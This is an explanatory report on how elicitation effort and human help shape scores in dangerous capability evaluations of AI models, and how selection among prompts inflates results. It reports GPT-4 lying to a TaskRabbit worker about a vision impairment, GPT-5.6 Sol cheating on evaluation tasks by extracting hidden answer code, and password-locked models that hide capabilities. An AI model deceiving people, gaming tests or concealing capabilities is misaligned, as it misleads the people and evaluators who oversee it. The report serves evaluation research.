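# Reporting elicitation effort in dangerous capability evaluations, and separating automated from human-guided elicitation

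## What is capability elicitation, and what counts as effort?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform, or help someone perform, a task that could cause serious harm. The usual subjects are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Many evaluations consist of written questions. Others are long practical tasks that the model carries out on a computer, or uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. AI developers run these evaluations before they release a model, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and independent groups such as the non-profit METR.

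*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous capability evaluations, calls them a key component of AI companies' safety policies and of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), developers use the results to judge the current model and to predict what future models will be able to do. A company that finds no dangerous capability may release a model with lighter safeguards, and if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), it usually cannot reverse that decision. A score that is too high can also do harm, by leading a company or a government to restrict a model that poses little danger.

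A model's score on a capability evaluation depends partly on how the evaluator tests it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks an evaluation into four steps. The evaluator chooses a measure of harm, builds a proxy task that resembles the harmful one, gets the best performance it can from the model on the proxy, and extrapolates from that performance to the original harm. The third step is elicitation, and if it falls short, the extrapolation starts from a score that is too low.

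### What elicitation involves

Elicitation is work done after training to bring out what a model can do. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common techniques: better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and placing the model inside a larger program or a group of models that criticise one another. Open Philanthropy, which funds research in this field, separates techniques that modify the model's weights, such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), from those that only change how people use the model.

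As a harmless example of these techniques, suppose the task is to write a program that reads a file of customer orders and prints the total sales for each month. The evaluator scores the program with hidden tests. The evaluator types a one-line request, and the model describes how to write the program but doesn't write it, so it scores zero.

The evaluator then rewrites the prompt to ask for complete, working code, specify the output format and tell the model to plan its steps first. The model now produces a program, but it crashes because the file contains dates in two formats and the code handles only one. Next the evaluator supplies an interpreter, a tool that lets the model run its code on a sample of the orders and read the error message. To use the interpreter, the model needs a scaffold, which is a program that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. With the scaffold, the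 model finds and fixes the crash but makes an arithmetic error. Model outputs are partly random, so a second attempt can turn out differently from the first. The evaluator allows five attempts, and the third program passes every check.

The result went from failure to success without any change to the model's weights, so the first score did not measure what the model could do. The last score may not have either, because the hidden checks picked out the successful attempt, and a user without those checks would have had to recognise it themselves.

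How far an evaluator should take this work depends on the question. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), sets the aim of elicitation as a level of performance relevant to what the evaluator wants to measure, which need not be the model's upper limit. For dangerous capabilities, the relevant level is usually what a threat actor could reach, and the evaluators stand in for that actor, the kind of person or group whose misuse of the model the test is meant to anticipate.

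### The parts of effort

Elicitation effort is what an evaluator spends on this work, and it comes in several currencies that do not convert neatly into one another.

The most familiar kind of effort is human time. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample report for an imaginary developer, in which six full-time researchers work on elicitation for eight weeks. Outside specialists spend another 120 person-hours on adversarial prompts, and subject experts give 40 hours of advice. At forty hours a week, the core team works 1,920 hours, about one person's working year. The figures are invented, but they give an idea of the scale of work the standard is meant for.

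How much an hour of elicitation achieves depends on who does it. UK AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft" and finds that current methods transfer poorly from one model or task to the next. Elicitors need to know which prompts, tools and scaffolds tend to help. They also need to know the subject, or they can neither write a good prompt nor tell a sound answer from a plausible one. Redwood Research therefore judges whether a testing team is adequate by comparing its labour and skills with the adversary's. In its example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the lone terrorists they stand in for, but do not outmatch the whole open-source community. The comparison is harder when the adversary is a state. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that evaluators may lack a state's resources and expertise, and that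 secrecy prevents them from finding out how large the gap is.

Another measure of effort is the number of iterations, which may differ greatly between two teams that each report 200 hours. In one iteration, the elicitor changes something, runs the model and reads what happened. In its example elicitation guidelines, which it offers as informed guesses, METR asks evaluators to do repeated rounds on a development set, the tasks reserved for refining the elicitation. In each round, they look for the main causes of failure and try to remove them. They stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure (METR's term for one that is easily fixed and does not reflect a limit of the model's ability) and with either all the other major types of failure or the five most important causes.

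Computation is the easiest part of effort to count. Evaluators commonly measure it in tokens, the fragments of words a model reads and writes. The sample report from McCaslin and colleagues allows 16,384 tokens per response, twice the fictional product's limit, and 120 seconds of running time, compared with the product's 30. More attempts per task and longer reasoning before each answer also use computation. So does refinement when a program does it, which means that refinement may take few person-hours but a lot of computation.

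The last part is access, which limits what the other parts can achieve. For example, extra hours can't go into fine-tuning if the evaluator isn't allowed to fine-tune the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the depth of access to the model, the information that comes with it, and the time allowed. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access exposes some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and permits fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access exposes the internals fully.

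Smaller concessions also matter, such as access to the model's written reasoning or to a version without training to refuse harmful requests, because they help an evaluator tell a refusal from an inability. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a "railfree" version of the model, its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The guide presumably saved METR from repeating some of OpenAI's elicitation work.

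Time is often the scarcest of these. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, whereas under the EU Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests. Deeper access does not solve this, because evaluators need time to use it.

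### Where people enter

People can shape a result at three points: before the scored runs, while they are under way, and after they have ended.

Before the scored runs, someone has to choose the prompt, tools and scaffold. In the customer-orders example, a person did this by reading each failure and changing the set-up. An elicitation is human-tuned if people chose and refined the prompt or scaffold in this way, and machine-tuned if a program or another model did the refining. The two methods can be combined, as when a person writes the first prompt and a program generates and tests variations on it. Under the International Network's guide, evaluators may use either method for prompts, but in both cases they should keep the tasks they use to refine the set-up separate from the test set, the tasks that supply the reported score.

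A scored run is unaided if nobody intervenes between the start and the result, and guided if a person supplies hints, corrections or choices while the model works. If the evaluator had watched the crash and typed "look at the date column", the run would have been guided. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) studies how to measure the effect of interventions such as checking an action before the model takes it and steering the model towards a different one. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends allowing more modest interventions to clear obstacles incidental to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA (a website's check that its visitor is human) or a failure of the computing infrastructure. METR's guidelines let evaluators patch a spurious failure and continue from that point. A run patched in this way is no longer unaided, even if the patch was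 trivial.

How the set-up was tuned is independent of whether a person helped the model during the run. If an engineer spends a month on a scaffold and then leaves the model alone, the result is human-tuned but unaided. A program may also optimise the prompt for a run in which an expert corrects the model at every turn.

After the runs, people may discard a run, repeat it or grade it, and METR's guidelines even permit them to count a run as a success if only a spurious failure prevented it from succeeding. These decisions can affect the result more than anything done earlier. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often tried to cheat. According to R&D World, the same runs gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when METR treated the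 cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these values a robust measurement.

### What "automated" means

The word "automated" can refer to the tuning, the runs or the grading, and readers may assume it covers all three. The International Network uses it only for grading. It calls an evaluation automated if the scoring involves no direct human judgement of whether individual answers are correct. The customer-orders task qualifies because the hidden checks grade each program, even though a person rewrote the prompt and provided the scaffold. The Network still asks evaluators to do plenty of work by hand, including reading transcripts and comparing a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements.

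NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide that the Network builds on, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Automatic grading saves labour each time the test runs, but people still have to write the test. UK AISI notes that automated question-and-answer tests in science need an initial burst of work from subject experts, and this work comes before anyone has begun to elicit a model's best performance. When a report describes an evaluation as automated, readers therefore still can't tell whether people tuned the elicitation or helped the model during the runs.

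### Errors in both directions

Too little effort produces under-elicitation, which means that evaluators get weaker performance from the model than a relevant user could have obtained. METR (2024) warned that results can easily mislead without deliberate work on elicitation, and that even after some work it remains unclear whether the model would show much stronger capabilities in other circumstances. Experienced developers have made this error. Anthropic, quoted in the 2024 forum post *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers, though it believed that the resulting gap was small. The EU Code requires methods that minimise under-elicitation and match the capabilities of potential misusers, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous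 Capability Evaluations* (2025).

The opposite error is to credit a model with what its evaluators supplied. Suppose the improved prompt had also mentioned that the orders file contains two date formats. The model would have avoided the crash, but a person would have done the part of the task it had failed. Under METR's guidelines, a failure is spurious if the model lacked information that would help on every task, such as today's date or how the tools work, and evaluators may supply that information. A failure for lack of a hint specific to one task reflects a real limit of the model. Elicitors can also introduce such hints unintentionally if they refine a prompt on the same tasks they later score.

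One evaluation can contain both errors if its prompt gives away part of the answer on some tasks and its token limit cuts the model off on others. There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

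## When a person helps, whose capability is being measured?

A score measures a model together with the procedure used to test it. The procedure includes everything except the model's weights, such as the prompt, tools, hints and grading rules. If a person writes part of the solution into the prompt, the run can succeed without showing that the model could have found that part itself.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) define a language model narrowly, as its parameters and architecture. They treat everything else, even the tokenizer, as background conditions of the test, though they admit that this choice is largely a convention. On their account, roughly, a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed whenever it tried. They prefer not to call the model an agent, so "tried" is meant loosely. This condition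 explains why elicitation is legitimate, because a model that refuses or misreads the instructions has not tried in the relevant sense, and its failure is weak evidence that it lacks the capability.

Whether a model can do something is a separate question from whether a user can do it with the model's help. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model that could not create it alone. Both questions matter for safety, but a run in which an expert corrects the model is direct evidence only of what users with similar expertise can do with it.

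*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if it performs well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Most of the help that evaluators give falls between these two.

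### What different kinds of help supply

Suppose a model is given the customer-orders task, which is to write a program that totals each month's sales. It writes a correct program but surrounds it with commentary, so the file fails the test. If a person deletes the commentary and the file then passes, the success still belongs to the model because the person added nothing to the solution.

A general reminder, such as "check your work before you submit", encourages a habit that would help on almost any task. It is harmless if it is in the prompt for every run. But if the evaluator types it only after seeing a wrong answer, it also reveals that the answer is wrong, which the model had failed to notice.

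An evaluator who splits the task into steps gives the model more help. They might tell it to read the file, convert the dates to one format, group the orders by month and add them up. Each step is easy, and working out the steps may be most of the difficulty of a long task. A scaffold that asks the model to write its own plan avoids this problem because it leaves the planning to the model.

After a task-specific hint, such as the one about the two date formats, the model just has to write a few lines of code, so the result shows only that it can do that.

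The help that is easiest to overlook is recognising which output is right. If the model writes five programs and a person picks the one that works, the person has told the model nothing, yet has supplied a judgement that the model may not have been able to make. How much this matters depends on how hard the answer is to check. A user can run a program and look at the totals, but someone without training may have no way to tell a sound laboratory plan from a plausible one. (Picking the best of several prompts raises a similar problem, which the next section takes up.)

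A rough test for all of these is whether the evaluator could have written down the help for every task before seeing the model fail. A formatting rule passes this test, but the hint about dates doesn't. Help that fails may still be worth studying, since some threat actors could supply it themselves, but the result describes a person and a model working together.

### METR's three types of failure

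METR's March 2024 guidelines approach the same problem by sorting a model's failures into three types. Spurious failures are easy to fix. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or loses track of something it read earlier. Tradeoff failures have an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix may make the model worse at other tasks. For example, a model may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens before finishing. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but cause mistakes on others.

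Evaluators correct spurious failures wherever they appear, including on the test set. They try to remove real failures during development but leave any that turn up in the scored runs. For tradeoffs, they may either patch the failures at test time, as they do spurious ones, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development set and let the remaining failures stand. In the AXRP podcast episode *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Beth Barnes of METR contrasted this sort of protocol with an ordinary benchmark, which is usually only a data set.

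METR's reason for correcting failures during the test is that the score should represent what someone could get from the model with a plausible amount of further work, and evaluators cannot do all of that work in advance. Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune away a refusal. If a company releases the model widely, thousands of users will try different prompts, and some will find a fix that the evaluators missed. METR also considered that a developer could game the evaluation by adjusting a model to fail its particular tasks while keeping most of its ability.

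To identify spurious failures, METR asks whether one fix would work on nearly all tasks, and whether a bug-fix, a little training data or a small change to the scaffold would be enough. For failures that come from the model's habits, it also asks whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the failure, whether GPT-4 could learn to identify examples accurately, and whether the failure recurs, mostly in the same direction. For example, always underestimating the difficulty of tasks is a bad habit, but errors in both directions probably mean the model is just poor at judging difficulty.

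These tests are sensible, but METR said it had not run a full evaluation by this method or confirmed experimentally that the three types are natural groups. The types can also be close to each other. METR lists giving up on a task with plenty of tokens left as spurious, and giving up too easily on a particular approach as a tradeoff. A reviewer who reads one transcript may be unable to tell which happened.

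Classifying failures as real or spurious can change the result considerably. Suppose a model passes 8 of 20 test tasks. One evaluator judges two of the failures spurious, counts them as successes, and reports a score of 50%. Another judges five failures spurious in the same runs and reports 65%. METR acknowledges in its overview of its evaluation resources that the score may be too high if evaluators wrongly treat failures as spurious, and too low if they treat spurious failures as real or if an easily fixed limitation never shows up as a distinct failure. Finding and correcting failures at test time may also take a lot of labour, which gives a hurried team a reason not to do it.

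METR's safeguards protect more against scores that are too low than against scores that are too high. Evaluators may not lower the total score by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat. If they suspect a spurious success, such as a wrong solution that gets a high mark because of a bug, METR recommends altering and rerunning the task only if the code clearly has a bug or a new human attempt shows that the task has become much easier. These rules make it harder for a developer to hide a dangerous capability, but they let some inflated scores stand. That is reasonable for a test meant to rule out danger, but much less suitable for supporting a claim about what the model does alone.

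METR requires evaluators to summarize why each failed run failed, so that a third party can read the transcripts and dispute the classification.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known argument over human help concerns a test from before these guidelines. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model in March 2023, described an experiment by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. In this account, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, replied that it had a vision impairment, and received the solution.

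The system card did not mention that a researcher had helped. Without that information, news outlets gave opposite accounts of why the model lied. TechCentral wrote that it had come up with the idea of lying "all by itself". Futurism reported that the model was following a prompt to hide that it was a robot. Futurism had apparently misread OpenAI's remark that testers had prompted the model to reason out loud.

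ARC later published a transcript with commentary, Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example*, which makes it possible to separate the contributions.

| Stage | What people did | What GPT-4 did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and should hire a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service. Gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 | Planned a clear job description, a fair price and a check of the login details |
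| Hiring | A researcher carried out the model's browsing commands by hand, described each page in text and was lenient about unclear commands | Wrote the advertisement, offered $20, chose a worker and answered the worker's question. The worker opened the account |
| Logging in to 2Captcha | The researcher deleted the model's next step and wrote a new one, pointing it back to the worker | Met another CAPTCHA and proposed handing it to a copy of itself |
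| Asking for more help | The researcher went on operating the browser | Asked the worker for the solution, sent a screenshot and entered the answer, then met a second CAPTCHA |
| The worker's question about robots | No intervention appears in the transcript | Decided to conceal that it was a robot and invented the vision impairment |
| The end | The researcher stopped the run | Left a five-star review and a tip before submitting the second answer, by which time the CAPTCHA had expired |

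According to this record, the model produced the lie, but the idea of hiring someone came from the prompt and the idea of going back to the worker came from the researcher. ARC withheld the exact wording of its standard prompt, so outsiders can't check whether anything in it related to honesty, although the false name had already given the model a role to play.

The researcher's step read "I cannot solve Captchas. However my Tasker does know how to solve Captchas." It is hard to classify even with METR's later scheme. The first sentence states a general fact about the model, which METR would let an evaluator supply on every task, but the second helps only on this task. ARC explained that at the time it let people help when the model got stuck for reasons that seemed fairly trivial, because it wanted to explore capabilities just beyond the reach of current models. That is a fair aim for exploratory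 work, but readers of the system card could not have known about it. In its next report, ARC let people change the model's behaviour only to get past refusals and gave no help when the model was stuck.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that people had directed GPT-4 much more than the system card or the press implied. In *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, a blogger describes finding her analysis after wondering how a model that could not pass a CAPTCHA had paid anyone. ARC had supplied the payment card. A later post on the same blog, *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, points out that the worker had already opened the account, which was the task in the prompt, before the model lied. The post argues that a fair researcher would have stopped when the model forgot that it could not solve CAPTCHAs, and that the extended run failed anyway.

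The critics are right that the run does not show a model getting past a CAPTCHA on its own, since GPT-4 needed a hint and still didn't log in. OpenAI also reported that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating and acquiring resources autonomously, though ARC had not been able to fine-tune them or test the final version. The objection is much weaker against the claim about deception, because the hint led to the conversation in which GPT-4 lied but did not suggest lying. One run is weak evidence that the model tends to deceive, but it is evidence that the model could produce a deceptive reply when that suited its task. The summary in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still describes GPT-4 as contacting the worker and posing as a visually impaired person, and does not mention the researcher.

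### Revealing a capability and teaching one

Hints during a run are visible in the transcript. Fine-tuning raises the same question of attribution less visibly, because it may reveal an ability the model already had or teach it a new one, and the final score can be the same either way.

Greenblatt and colleagues studied revealing on its own by building models whose hidden abilities they knew. They trained a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the strong performance by fine-tuning without the password.

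On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, possibly because one letter carries less information than a whole program. Two other results are stronger evidence that fine-tuning revealed capabilities rather than taught them. Fine-tuning on one capability could unlock others, even some behind different passwords, which the demonstrations could hardly have taught. And when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up more accurate than Llama 7B, so at least the extra accuracy must have come from somewhere other than the demonstrations. The locked models still fell short of their full performance, so poor demonstrations can leave part of a capability hidden.

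Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, ran a follow-up comparing several techniques on models with hidden capabilities. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model a few examples in the prompt, or writing the start of its answer, worked moderately well. Steering its internal activity did not work.

METR's guidelines suggest using a password-locked model to check a whole evaluation, since a good procedure should give the same score with or without the lock. This check is limited because the experimenters add the lock themselves, whereas nobody knows beforehand whether an ordinary model has hidden capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning which undoes a model's safety training may either elicit hidden capabilities or reintroduce lost ones.

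Later work therefore measures how much information the training supplies. Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, found that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, a hundred parameters hold 200 bytes, about the length of a sentence or two of plain text. That seems too little to contain a new skill, so most of what the training brought out was probably already there.

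*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) turns this intuition into a measure. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, encoding that answer with the model takes −log₂ p bits, so a one-in-four guess takes two bits. The excess description length is the total number of bits needed to encode every training answer, using the model as it was just before it learned from that answer, minus the total for the same answers using the final model. This difference is the predictive information that the model has absorbed from the data.

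Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each train on 100 questions and finish with a loss of 0.1 bits per answer. The first could already answer the questions, but in the wrong format. Its loss was 5 bits on each of the first two answers and 0.1 on each of the other 98, for a total of 19.8 bits. The final model would lose 10 bits on the same 100 answers, and subtracting these leaves an excess of 9.8. The second model started by guessing among four options and improved steadily, so its loss averaged about 1.05 bits per answer, or 105 in total, and its excess is 95. Both models end up equally accurate, but the second took in nearly ten times as much information from training. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies this measure to language models and reports that, when training elicits a capability, a few bits in a single example can often bring the model to a large part of its maximum performance.

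This reasoning does not apply to a hint given during a run. A four-digit code contains only about 13 bits, but if a task depends on the code and a person supplies it, the person has done the decisive part of the task. A small amount of information suggests that training revealed a capability the model already had only when the information improves performance across many tasks that the training did not cover.

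The distinction also doesn't settle what an evaluator should count. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their definition of possessing a capability fits misuse by people who can only send prompts, but leaves out capabilities that users with the weights could easily obtain by fine-tuning. If a developer plans to publish the weights, a skill the model could learn in a few hours of training is part of the danger, even if the model didn't have it beforehand.

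### Decisions after the run

People can change what a result means without intervening during the run. The clearest example is METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 on the same runs, depending on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

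A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator treats cheating. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly twice and cheating six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts (two out of four), and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so such differences on the longest tasks can change it a lot.

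Each choice also credits the model with something different. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard practice, measures what the model achieved within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving problems it avoided, although finding a hole in a test environment takes skill and could itself be worrying in a cyber evaluation. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains the problem in similar terms for general readers.

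The statistical uncertainty is large too. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours under the standard rule, and from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work) when METR discards the cheating attempts. Neither interval accounts for uncertainty about which rule to use, so a reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would underestimate how unsure METR was.

METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the cheating rate may result from how the evaluators wrote them. METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

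## How does trying many prompts change the score?

When an evaluator tries many prompts and reports the highest score, that score rises for two reasons. Some prompts work better than others, and trying more of them makes finding a good one more likely. Scores are also noisy, so the highest score is likely to come partly from luck on the tasks tested. Only the gain from a better prompt carries over to new tasks. The gain from luck is called the selection effect, or the winner's curse.

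### Twenty equally good prompts

Suppose an evaluator writes 20 equally good prompts and tries each one on the same 50 tasks. With each prompt, the model has a 20% chance of passing any given task, and all outcomes are independent.

Each prompt should pass about 10 of the 50 tasks, but the actual number varies. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true rate, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p on n tasks. Here it is √(0.2 × 0.8/50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points, so a score of 14% or 26% is unremarkable.

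The largest of 20 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of the 20 prompts should score about 20 + 1.87 × 5.7, or 31%. A single prompt has only a 6% chance of scoring at least 30%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 71%. On new tasks, the winning prompt's expected score is 20%, the same as every other prompt's.

The selection effect grows slowly with the number of prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the multiplier as about 1.03 for the best of four prompts and 1.77 for the best of 16. In this example, trying 16 prompts instead of four raises the expected best score from about 26% to 30%. The effect shrinks with more tasks. Using 200 tasks instead of 50 halves the standard error, so the best of 20 prompts should score about 25%.

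The example exaggerates the effect if tasks differ in difficulty. If the model always passes ten of the tasks and always fails the other forty, whatever the prompt, then all 20 prompts score 20% and picking the best one doesn't inflate the score. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error suits the wider population and tends to be too large for the fixed set. An easy batch of tasks helps every prompt equally, so only noise that differs from prompt to prompt can produce a selection effect.

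### When some prompts are better

Real prompts differ in quality. Suppose the true success rates of the 20 prompts vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, the same as that of the noise. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the highest should be near 35%. In Hu and Tang's model, if the errors are independent, the real share of the best-scoring prompt's lead over the average is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of the true rates and e is that of the noise. Here that share is one half, so the prompt's true rate is about 27%. The search was worth doing, but the reported score is 7 or 8 points too high.

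Hu and Tang measured the effect in small open-weight Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for harmless tasks, such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instruction. In the basic set-up, the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a selection set, and every round used the same set. The researchers also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items. The final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out accuracy when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

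The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites were real improvements on the version they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task. When the researchers picked the best rewrite by its score on 16 items, between 1 and 51% of its apparent lead over the average rewrite held up on other items. With 16 validation items, the prompt optimisers GEPA and MIPROv2 overstated their gains by up to 26 and 7 points respectively. These were mostly small models with simple instructions, so the numbers may not transfer to a frontier model in an elaborate scaffold. Some overstatement should still occur there, because it arises when people use a noisy score to choose among prompts and then report the winner's score.

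Selection noise may also cause under-elicitation. Once a prompt has been selected because of a lucky score, later prompts have to beat that inflated score, and the evaluator may discard a better prompt because it scored lower. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it as a cause. Drawing a new selection set for every round did not improve the final result in the one setting where they tried it.

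### Many attempts at one task

An evaluator can also keep the same prompt and give the model several attempts at each task, counting the task as passed if any attempt succeeds. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

Unlike the 31% in the earlier example, this result would hold up on fresh tasks if the model again had 20 attempts at each. But a user might not benefit as much as the score suggests, because the evaluator identifies correct outputs with an answer key that the user doesn't have. On average, one of the 20 outputs is right, so a user who can't tell which and picks at random has a 5% chance of success, the same as with a single attempt.

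Most users would fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a user accepts every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones, and acts on the first answer they accept. About a third of the answers this user accepts are correct (0.05 out of 0.05 + 0.095). Even with this fairly good check, the user's chance of ending up with a correct answer is about 33%, only about half of the 64%.

How well someone can check the model's outputs depends on the task and the person. A user can run a program and see whether it works, but a laboratory procedure may take weeks to test. UK AISI points out that malicious actors vary widely in their expertise at assessing outputs, so the same pass@20 score may reflect what an expert could get from the model but greatly overstate what a novice could. Failed attempts can also set the user back, for instance by alerting the target of an attack.

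The 64% also depends on how the 5% is spread across tasks. If the model reliably solves one task in 20 and can never solve the others, its average will still be 5% after 20 attempts at each. In an example from NIST, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of reasoning questions, one about tables of data and one about logical validity. On the logic questions, the models were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another, so repeated attempts should help more there.

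The International Network therefore asks evaluators to document how they combine multiple attempts at a task. In the example, the average over attempts is 5% and pass@20 is 64%. A majority vote doesn't require an answer key, but it will rarely select an answer that appears only once in 20 attempts.

### The expected best score

If a report says only that the best prompt scored 30%, readers can't tell whether the evaluator tried two prompts or two hundred. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) addressed the same problem for hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training a model. They proposed that researchers publish a curve showing the expected best score after one try, two tries, and so on up to the number they made. Evaluators can calculate the same curve for prompts.

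Let F(v) be the fraction of the observed scores that are no higher than v. The best of n independent tries is no higher than v only if all n of them are, which has probability F(v)^n. Write F(v−) for the fraction of scores strictly below v. The probability that the best score is exactly v is then F(v)^n − F(v−)^n, and the expected best score is

Σ v [F(v)^n − F(v−)^n],

where the sum runs over the different observed scores. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) contains an earlier derivation of the expected best of n runs.

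Suppose five prompts scored 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30%. For one try, the formula gives the average, 17.4%. For three tries, the probabilities that the best score is 10, 12, 15, 20 or 30% are 0.008, 0.056, 0.152, 0.296 and 0.488. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives an expected best score of 23.6%.

| Prompts tried | Expected best, Dodge and colleagues' formula | Expected best, unbiased formula |
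|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4% | 17.4% |
| 2 | 21.2% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 23.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 25.2% | 28.0% |
| 5 | 26.3% | 30.0% |

The number of trials can change which of two systems looks better. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of a simple statistical classifier and a neural network. The classifier had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to ten trials, and the neural network did better with larger budgets. The ranking of two AI models could likewise depend on how many prompts the evaluator tried on each.

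The last column of the table uses a formula from Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), who proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the original formula gives results that are too low on average. The original treats the n tries as draws with replacement, so the same prompt can come up twice. Their alternative averages the best score over every set of n different prompts. Of the ten ways to choose three prompts from the five, six include the 30% prompt, three have a best score of 20% and one has a best score of 15%, so the average is 25.5%. Tang and colleagues also tested a common way of putting confidence intervals on the curve. In simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by the twentieth try.

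Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They accepted that their formula was biased, but showed that the unbiased one varies more from one set of experiments to the next. In their tests, the biased formula had a smaller average squared error and picked the wrong model as the better one less often, so they still recommended it. Squared error penalizes underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally, so an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid underestimating a dangerous capability has a reason to prefer the unbiased formula. Both formulas give rough estimates with five prompts, and *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that show the uncertainty.

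Neither formula removes the selection effect, because both use the measured scores without correcting them. If the evaluator with 20 equally good prompts drew this curve, it would typically rise from 20% to about 30%, and a reader might conclude that the search had found better prompts. To avoid this, the evaluator would have to score every prompt on tasks not used to choose or refine it.

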